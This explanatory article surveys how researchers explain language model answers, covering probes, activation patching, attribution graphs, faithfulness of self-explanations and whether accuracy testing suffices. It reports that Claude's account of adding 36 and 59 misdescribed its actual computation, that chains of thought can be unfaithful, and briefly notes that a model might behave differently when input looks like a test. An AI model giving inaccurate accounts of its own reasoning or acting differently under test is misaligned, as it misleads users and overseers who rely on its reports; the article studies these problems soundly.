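# Explaining why language models reach their answers: internal analysis, behavioural tests and direct questioning

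## What it means to ask why a model gave an answer

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them for work where the reasons for an answer matter as well as the answer, such as checking facts or assessing patients. Explaining an answer means saying why the model produced it rather than a different one. Researchers investigate this in three ways: tracing the computation inside the model, varying the input to see which changes alter the answer, and asking the model. These methods can give conflicting results, partly because "why" can refer to several different questions.

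### How a model produces an answer

A model first splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them in a modern model, according to *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025). At every layer the model computes a new list of numbers for each position in the text. Such a list, for one layer and one position, is an activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of a single layer, which in words comes to this:

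new activation = old activation + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier positions, so the numbers at the word "pain" can reflect the word "chest" just before it. The feed-forward update works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the list it receives, so information from early layers can still be present after the last layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes. It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. A one-paragraph answer may take a hundred or more rounds. When the program draws tokens at random, the same question can get different answers on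 different runs.

A model's weights, also called parameters, determine what its layers do to the numbers. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights, and their values are set by training rather than by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in a large body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the model learns its own strategies during training and that its developers cannot read them directly. An engineer can print every weight and record every activation without being able to explain the model's answer, whereas in a conventional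 diagnostic program they could point to the rule that produced a diagnosis.

### Four questions in one word

Suppose a clinician tells a model that a man in his sixties has chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. The model answers that he has heart disease. When the clinician asks why, the model cites the chest pain and doesn't mention his age. She then submits the same description but puts the man in his forties, and the model answers that he does not have heart disease.

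This illustrative case adapts a figure from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in which two patient profiles differ only in age and the model changes its answer. The second profile is a counterfactual input, meaning a version of the original with one or a few details changed.

"Why did the model say heart disease?" can now mean any of the following.

1. **Which internal steps caused the answer?** A reply to this is a mechanistic explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take the notion from the philosophy of science, where it means an account of the parts of a system and of how their organised activity produces the thing to be explained. Here it would follow the patient's age from its token through the layers to the point where it raised the probability of "yes".
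2. **Which features of the input did the answer depend on?** Age, at least, since changing the age alone reversed the answer. One can know this and know nothing about the layers.
3. **What reasons support the answer?** Chest pain is a recognised sign of heart disease. A cardiologist could accept that reason whatever went on inside the model.
4. **What in training produced the tendency?** Perhaps the training text tied heart disease to old age so often that the model learned to lean on age heavily. That would be a claim about the model's history, and it would take evidence about the training to support it.

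A good reply to one version of the "why" question can leave the others open. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who complain that language models cannot explain themselves have confused explaining an answer with tracing the mechanism that produced it. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer sensible if they were true, and a model can supply those.

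This seems right as an account of ordinary conversation. It also works for the clinician when she is asking about the patient, because she can check the chest pain against his record and judge its weight herself. But when she is asking about the model, for instance whether to use it on the next hundred patients, she needs to know that age can decide its answer. A medically sound reason that leaves out age gives her the wrong expectation about younger patients.

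### Three routes to an explanation

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a model as a pipeline from inputs to hidden representations to outputs. The three ways of explaining an answer examine this pipeline at different points.

Internal analysis examines the computation between the input and the answer. Researchers record activations and alter them, for example by copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see what it causes. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that much of the field is about finding out what information a network holds and what information it uses. In the heart-disease case, a researcher could probably find the patient's age in the activations, since it was in the input. But to show that the age affected the answer,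 she would have to alter those activations and see the answer change. Internal analysis is the direct way to find the steps that caused an answer, and it can also reveal which parts of the input those steps drew on. It can't establish whether chest pain is good evidence of heart disease, which is a medical question.

In a behavioural test, the researcher varies the input, compares the outputs and infers what the model responds to, without examining its internal steps. The clinician did this when she changed the age. Her test gives direct evidence of how the answer depends on the input, provided that she repeats it often enough to rule out the random draw as the cause of the switch. It gives much less evidence about the internal steps, because many different procedures can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. This is a common reason for looking inside models. Williams and colleagues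 nevertheless warn against treating behavioural and internal work as competing approaches. Unusual cases and patterns of failure can narrow down which procedure a model follows, and an internal component explains something only once researchers have shown that it affects what the model does.

Asking the model yields a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer. This is by far the easiest of the three to obtain, because it needs no access to the weights, and the user can ask follow-up questions. It most reliably supplies supporting reasons, good or bad, which the reader can check against the facts of the case. It may also contain true information about what the answer depended on, or even about the steps that led to it, but the clinician cannot tell from the wording whether it does.

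None of these methods can trace an answer back to training without extra work. To find out when a tendency appeared, researchers can apply any of them to copies of the model that its developers saved at successive stages of training. Mayne and colleagues did this with saved versions of the model Olmo 3 to follow how the quality of its explanations changed. Identifying the training examples responsible for a tendency requires a separate investigation.

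### An explanation is also generated text

When the clinician asks for a reason, the model generates one token by token, just as it generated the diagnosis. No step checks the explanation against the computation that produced the diagnosis. Attention carries information forward from earlier positions in the text, so the explanation could include some information about that computation, but only experiments can show whether it does.

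A model's explanations can also come from its training text. People often explain themselves in writing, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that models have learned the pattern, including words like "because" and "therefore". A model trained on medical text could give chest pain as the reason for a diagnosis that somebody else had made.

It also matters when the model writes the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders as probabilities, where the upright bar means "given":

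- Answer first: p(answer | question), then p(explanation | question, answer)
- Reasoning first: p(reasoning | question), then p(answer | question, reasoning)

When a model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. It is a post-hoc justification, which may or may not describe what caused the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. Researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to improve accuracy on problems with several steps. The model computes its answer from both the question and the written reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

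A model's computation may not follow the steps it writes down. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. The chain of thought gives the product of 2 and 3 as 6 and their sum as 23, then compares 6 with 5 and concludes "yes". The conclusion is correct, but the model cannot have used the sum it wrote down to reach it. Another model in the same illustration answers "yes" to any question about prime numbers, whatever it writes beforehand.

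Training can also distort what a chain of thought reveals. Bau calls it a partial window and advises reading it with caution, because it is another output of the network. Developers train models to keep offensive or biased statements out of their text, and this training also affects the written reasoning. A bias could therefore affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

In a summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish between whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning and whether it helped produce the answer. They study accurate description. They argue that more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so fewer explanations will have helped cause the answers they explain. On this view, an explanation written after the answer can still be accurate. If the model in the heart-disease case had answered first and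 then cited the patient's age, the explanation would not have affected the answer, but the clinician would still have learned something true from it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged NLP researchers to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its answer. In the case above, citing the chest pain is highly plausible but not very faithful, because changing the age showed that age mattered. It may still be partly faithful, since the change doesn't show whether the model would have said "yes" to a man in his sixties without chest pain. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such mixed cases to be normal. An explanation is an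 approximation and loses information, so they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of looking for completely faithful explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to have. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. In medicine, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Transparent Reasoning* that explanations which omit important clinical cues can lead to unsafe decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

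An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misreports what the model relied on. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Plausible to Actionable*, but view self-explanations more favourably. They hold that a self-explanation can be plausible, doubtful in its faithfulness and still a good basis for action. The two views are compatible as long as nobody treats usefulness as evidence of faithfulness.

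The phrase "reasoning process" is a weakness in the definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Researchers' tests instead rest on assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Many different procedures can perform the same task, which is strong evidence against that assumption.

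Mayne and colleagues adopt a more practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. In the heart-disease case, an explanation that cites only the chest pain fails this test, because a reader would expect the younger man, who has the same pain, to get the same diagnosis. The criterion's advantage is that anyone who can run the model can apply it. But it ties faithfulness much more closely to what the answer depends on than to the steps that produced it, so an explanation could fully meet the criterion and still leave the mechanism unknown.

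## The argument that accurate prediction is enough

If an explanation can meet a sensible standard and still leave the mechanism unknown, the clinician may wonder whether she needs the mechanism at all. She wants to know how often the model will be right about her next hundred patients. To find out, she could run it on a few thousand past patients whose diagnoses cardiologists have confirmed, and count the mistakes. The case for stopping there runs as follows:

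1. The system's job is to give correct outputs, such as diagnoses.
2. People can measure how often its outputs are correct without knowing how it computes them.
3. It will go on being correct about as often as it was when they measured it.
4. How far people should trust a system depends on how often it is correct.
5. They can therefore decide how far to trust it from the measurement alone.

The argument's conclusion is that someone can decide whether to rely on a system without answering any of the four "why" questions. Most of the serious objections concern the assumption that the system will stay as accurate as it was in testing.

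### Prediction as the test of a model

An influential version of the argument comes from statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among people who analyse data. Both treat nature as a black box that turns variables, such as a patient's test results, into a response, such as survival or death. Statisticians in the larger culture assume a formula for the inside of the box and estimate its parameters. Those in the smaller one, about 2% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, leave the inside unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts the response well. They judge the algorithm on a test set, which consists of cases they kept back while building it.

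Breiman had come to this view during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether compounds contained chlorine, but had too few chemists to examine all the measurements. Breiman had data on 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 to build a decision tree (a branching series of yes–no questions) and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The same kind of test could also show that a model was not good enough, as it did when he tried to predict Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables. On two years of held-back data, the method raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

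Breiman also had a reason to distrust the explanations that readable formulas seem to offer. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a prediction formula, and many of the resulting formulas usually have almost the same error, though each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Similarly, when he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test set. A formula that fits the data well therefore may not describe nature's mechanism. These results should also worry anyone who relies on test scores, because models that perform equally well on the test set can still make different predictions on new kinds of input.

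Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to find out why the model works. He illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients. Guessing that everyone survived gave an error rate of 20.6%, and logistic regression, a standard method that is easy to interpret, reduced it only to 17.4%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%. To find out what the forest relied on, Breiman used a behavioural test, scrambling the values of one variable at a time and measuring how much the error rose. Two variables stood out, and either one alone predicted survival with 14.3% error. Using only the two variables that had looked most important in the logistic regression gave 22.9% error, which is worse than guessing that everyone survived.

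Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, set out why the model that predicts best may not be the one that describes the causes correctly. Her starting point is a standard formula for a model's expected squared error on a new case:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise adds 100 to the expected squared prediction error. A correct model with many parameters has no bias but an estimation variance of 20, so its total error is 120. A simpler model has a squared bias of 5 because it leaves out a weak cause, but its estimation variance is only 10, so its total error is 115 and it predicts better than the correct model.

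So predictions can be accurate without a true causal account behind them. This helps the argument, but it also means that accurate predictions don't prove a causal account true. Shmueli thinks science needs both explanation and prediction, and that researchers in many fields neglect prediction. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found only seven that built or tested predictive models properly.

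Breiman and Shmueli were writing about models of something else, such as ozone or disease. A person who asks why a language model gave an answer wants to understand the model itself, so the model takes the place of nature in Breiman's picture. Brad Efron, a Stanford statistician who replied to Breiman, thought prediction alone was only occasionally sufficient even in the original setting. He wrote that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that the doctor who first studied the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease.

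### The precedent of medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give paracetamol as another example and argue that people trust such drugs mainly because of clinical trials and the institutions that certify the results. Convincing mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

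These precedents support a stricter test than accuracy on past records. In a randomised trial, researchers measure a drug's effect by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. A test on past records measures only whether a model's outputs match those records, not whether patients do better when doctors act on the outputs. To hold a model to the same standard as a drug, a hospital would have to run trials of doctors using the model.

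Babic and colleagues want a model to be justifiable as well as reliable. They build on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

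On this view, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney needs normative reasons, which are those that bear on whether the decision is justified. These include how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether race played any part. People can supply these reasons by examining the algorithm's decisions and their consequences, just as an appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking about the judge's private motives. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

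Two of their own examples make the conclusion harder to accept. One is a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. It shows, as they intend, that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it. But people lose trust in this algorithm because they can read the rule. If the algorithm were opaque, auditors would probably find the rule only if they had thought to record what cars the patients drove.

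The other example is a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The hospital's rationale may hold if the white patients really are sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. The hospital therefore has to find out what caused the disparity before it can justify its decisions. It might do so by following up the patients it refused, without examining the model's internals, so this example doesn't yet make a case for mechanistic explanation.

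Much of the pessimism about explanation in *Justifiability and AI* concerns tools such as LIME. To explain one decision, such as a refused loan, LIME fits a simple linear model that gives the same result for that applicant. A linear model can match a more complex one for one applicant without matching it for others, so the explanation may be wrong for the next applicant. This is a good objection to LIME, but LIME works from inputs and outputs, so the objection doesn't settle what researchers could learn from a network's internal steps.

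Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also thinks that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. An explanation of a weather forecast might be interesting, but nobody does wrong by using the forecast without one. Refusing someone a loan does require an explanation, and for such decisions Robbins would exclude opaque machine learning and use only rules that people have written. He adds that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and they could program those in directly. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission-test scores and still need data to decide how to weight them. That reply seems right, but it works less well for a language model, because free text can reveal a person's age, sex or nationality along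 with the information the designers meant the model to consider.

### Using a model that people can read

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, distinguish explaining an opaque model afterwards from using one that is simple enough to understand directly, such as a short decision tree. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that designers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her position is a strong challenge to the prediction argument because it is compatible with judging models by their accuracy. If a readable model is just as accurate as an opaque one, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

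Breiman illustrates the appeal of a readable model with a decision tree he built to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One branch separated off a district with longer delays, and after he presented the tree to the state's judges, he heard one remark that he had known those people were dragging their feet. The judges could compare the branch with what they knew of the courts, which nobody can do with the combined vote of a hundred trees.

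The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies a great deal between tasks. Breiman compared single trees with random forests on ten sets of data. For diabetes, the tree's error rate was 25.3% and the forest's was 24.2%, a small loss in exchange for a model people can read. For breast cancer, the rates were 5.9% and 2.9%, a difference of 30 mistakes in every thousand cases. For recognising letters, they were 12.4% and 3.4%. A single tree is only one kind of readable model, and Breiman also found that many different models can be almost equally accurate. This gives some hope that a more accurate readable model exists for a given task, though developers would have to look for it.

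Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model. Babic and colleagues favour simple models where they work, but think replacing a complex model of text or images may be impossible. Rudin's challenge still applies to whether to use a language model at all. If the clinician only wants to estimate the risk of heart disease from age, cholesterol and blood pressure, she could use a short scoring formula.

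### The pneumonia model

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which high accuracy would have been a poor guide. Among models predicting which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, a neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals typically sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. Without that treatment, they faced a higher risk than other patients.

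An ordinary test would miss the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma died, compared with 10 in 100 of the others, but that 20 in 100 of those with asthma would have died without intensive care. A model that puts their risk at 5% is accurate on both the records used to build it and the test set, because the patients with asthma in both went to intensive care. A larger test set from the same hospitals would give the same figure. But a hospital that used the model to choose which patients to treat at home would send home people whose risk there was 20%.

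D. R. Cox, an Oxford statistician, had raised the general problem in his published reply to Breiman. He pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those that produced the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage and answered, "I agree." The theory behind Breiman's approach assumed that all the data came from one unchanging distribution. In the pneumonia case, using the model would itself have changed the conditions by taking patients out of intensive care.

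A defender of measurement can reasonably reply that the testers measured the wrong thing, and that a better test would have caught the error. The model correctly estimated the risk of death under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know the risk without intensive care.

A better test would have exposed the problem, but it is hard to run. The records contain few patients with asthma who stayed at home, and no hospital could ethically send some home to see what happened. An easier check would be to give the model pairs of imaginary patients who differ only in whether they have asthma, and ask doctors whether the predicted risk changes in the right direction. That would expose the problem in minutes, if somebody thought to check asthma. In a readable model, any doctor could notice the weight on asthma. Caruana's team preferred less accurate models of this kind, in which they could adjust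 the weight to fit medical knowledge.

The pneumonia case therefore shows that people may need to learn what a model depends on before they can design the right test. They could learn this by reading a simple model or by running a wide enough set of behavioural tests, so the case doesn't show that they have to trace the model's internal steps.

### Why language models are harder to measure

The pneumonia network predicted a single number from a fixed list of inputs, and its predictions could be checked against records of who had died. Success at predicting the next word is a poor measure of whether a language model's answers are correct, because a good predictor of text will also reproduce common mistakes. Applying the prediction argument to a language model therefore first requires choosing some other task and deciding what counts as doing it well.

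Chatbots are hard to test because users can ask about anything and find new uses for them after the developers have finished testing. The developers can't draw a sample of requests that nobody has thought of yet. The number of possible inputs is a lesser difficulty. One of the data sets that Breiman used consisted of handwritten digits, each an image of 256 pixels. The number of possible images is enormous, yet a test on two thousand of them can be informative as long as people go on writing digits in much the same way.

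Even within a single use, a model's accuracy can change with the mix of cases. Suppose the clinician tests her model on 1,000 past patients. It is correct for 96% of the 900 who are over fifty and 70% of the 100 who are younger, or 93.4% overall. At another clinic, where half the patients are under fifty, the same model would be correct 83% of the time. Reporting the two age groups separately would solve this, but the clinician has to know that age matters. She could check each variable in a spreadsheet of 19, but in free text the difference could be a patient's dialect or the order in which a nurse wrote down the symptoms.

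It can also be hard to establish whether an answer is right. A chemist can test whether a compound contains chlorine, but no such test exists for a summary of a long report or advice on whether to change jobs, so developers often have to ask people to rate the answers. Raters favour answers that seem good to them, and these can be wrong, just as an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Some errors are never discovered. Robbins asks how anyone would know that an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan, since the applicant sees only the refusal.

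Ruling out rare but serious errors takes a very large number of tests. If a model makes a harmful mistake in a proportion p of its answers, the chance that n independent tests reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 tests with no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A service that gives 100,000 answers a day could then give about 300 harmful ones daily. Even this estimate assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers and that the model does not behave differently when its input looks like a test.

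Testers can write new inputs for a language model with little effort and run thousands of variations in an afternoon, which nobody could do with patients. This makes it much easier to look for unexpected dependencies, but the testers still have to choose which variations to try.

### When measurement is enough

Some uses of a language model are close to the problems that Breiman had in mind. Suppose that a clinic uses one only to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". The instructions never change, and neither does the version of the model. Nurses have labelled several thousand past messages, and they go on checking a random sample every week, including messages that the model marked as routine. The clinic can then decide whether to rely on the model without knowing anything about its layers. More generally, the argument goes through when these conditions hold:

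- The measurement concerns what will happen when people act on the outputs, including any change that acting on them brings about.
- The test cases resemble the cases in use, for each group of people who could suffer from the errors, and someone keeps checking as the cases change.
- People can tell right answers from wrong ones soon enough to correct the mistakes.
- There are enough tests to detect errors as rare as the worst ones the users could accept.
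- Nobody affected is entitled to reasons that the measurement can't supply.

The pneumonia model fails the first condition, and a general-purpose chatbot will often fail several. Mechanistic explanation isn't always the remedy. If the nurses' labels are unreliable, the clinic needs better labels. If a patient is entitled to reasons for a decision, Babic and colleagues are right that a description of the mechanism might not give him any. Knowing how a model works matters most when people have to use it in conditions they can't test in advance, because they then need a reason other than its past record to expect it to keep working.

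Whether accurate prediction is enough for the clinician depends on what she asks the model to do. If she has checked its diagnoses separately for younger and older patients like hers, and keeps checking them, she can reasonably use it to flag possible heart disease for a cardiologist to confirm. If she then asks it which drug to prescribe for a patient who also has kidney disease, it will answer just as fluently, but her count of correct diagnoses gives her almost no basis for deciding whether to follow its advice.

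## Explaining an answer from the model's internal computation

If a mechanistic explanation identified steps that the model also uses on untested kinds of question, it could give the clinician reason to rely on the model's advice about them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations. They first try to find out what a model's activations represent, then test which activations affect the answer, and link these into a chain of steps from input to output.

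### What an activation represents

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To find out whether a model represents a patient's age group, a researcher could run it on several thousand case descriptions, record the activation at the last word of each, and label it "over fifty" or "under fifty". A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation and computes a score:

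score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + … + constant

A positive score means "over fifty". If the probe also classifies new descriptions correctly, the activations contain information about age that a simple calculation can extract, but the model may not use that information.

A probe finds only what the researcher has thought to look for. Reading the individual neurons doesn't solve this, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attribute this partly to superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers try to separate the concepts again with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

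activation ≈ constant + (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the activation. Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the feature strengths are zero for any one activation. Researchers label each feature after training, by reading the passages in which it is most active, rather than specifying the concepts in advance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

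Feature labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could measure the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can check a feature labelled "chest pain" as completely. Features can also be narrower than their labels. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes with the word "during", and found no single feature that was active on all twelve.

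### What an activation causes

In ablation, a researcher removes an activation, for instance by setting its numbers to zero or to their average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the computation run. If the answer changes, the activation probably mattered. But zeros may be unlike anything that normally occurs at that point in the model, so the answer could also have changed because the unusual values disrupted the computation in general.

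Activation patching reduces this problem by using numbers from a real run. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the source run into the target run, and measures how far the target run's answer moves towards the source's. She usually measures this in logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For a yes–no question, the logit difference is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The normalised version is:

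effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

In an example with invented numbers, the logit difference is 4 for the heart-disease patient in his sixties (the source) and −2 for the otherwise identical patient in his forties (the target). The researcher copies the activation at the patient's age, in a middle layer, from the first run into the second. The logit difference in the second run rises to 2.5, so the model now answers "yes" for the younger man. The effect is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. It would be 0 if the patch left the logit difference unchanged and 1 if the patch raised it to the source's value.

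One such number is informative only when compared with others. At the very start of the computation, patching the age gives an effect of 1 because it is the same as typing in a different age. After the last layer, patching the final position also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that position. Researchers therefore repeat the patch at each layer and position. If the effect at the age falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between layers 12 and 16 while the effect at the final position rises, those layers probably moved the relevant information from the age to the final position.

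The ratio becomes unstable when the two runs give nearly the same answer, because its denominator is then close to zero. Effects from different components don't have to add up to 1, because two components may carry the same information, or one may have an effect only in combination with another. Researchers also use patching to check whether a model's reports about itself depend on the states they describe.

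The strength of a change also affects what can be concluded from it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the right language each time, which is good evidence that the three languages share part of the computation. But the team had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. This shows that the features can change the answer, but it is less certain how much they contribute at their normal strength.

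### Linking the steps

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some part of a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues find circuits by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one particular token. They build it as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward updates. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the updates do to an activation instead of the activation itself. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
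2. They run the original model on a prompt and keep a record of which earlier positions its attention drew on. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They calculate the influence of each active feature on each later one, which is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They delete the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. They then group similar features by hand.

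The graph describes the replacement model, so it's a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the same features in the original and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, although its one-word answer didn't show this. The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut also contributed to the answer.

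### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known use of these graphs compares a model's computation with its own account of it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. They found two main sets of steps running in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and from there to one for a sum near 92.
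- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that pair of endings. This works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and it led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers close to 92, only 95 ends in 5, and the last layers combined the two results to give that answer.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing groups of features in the original model, setting each to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 suppressed the rest of the last-digit steps but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Reversing the features for rough size had the opposite effect. With the 6 reversed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Reversing the 9 should then have produced an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers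 therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The evidence for the separation between the two sets of steps is stronger than the evidence for any single arrow in the diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the same sum in conversation, and it again answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. The graph contains no carrying and no separate addition of the tens.

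The researchers computed a new graph for the 95 in the conversation, to check whether the model had used the school method there and its other method only for the bare sum. They found the same kinds of features as before. The two graphs are good evidence that the explanation misdescribed how the model reached the answer, although it was right that the model combined the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit.

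Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the repeated adjustment of its weights separately produced the steps it uses to add. Their graphs support the claim about adding better than the claim about explaining, because the researchers traced the model's answer and not its explanation.

Someone who believed the model's account would still predict its answers well, because both methods give correct sums. Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps readers predict a model's answers, so the account would do quite well by their criterion. Only examining the internal steps, or perhaps carefully studying the model's mistakes, could reveal that the account misdescribes the mechanism.

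The traced steps also appeared in contexts that nobody would have thought to test. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation ended from its start time and usual length. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Knowing where a model reuses a step could help people judge it outside the tested cases, although this example concerns only a small piece of arithmetic.

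### How much of a model's behaviour the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement of a method they built, on prompts they chose. They took their published examples from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

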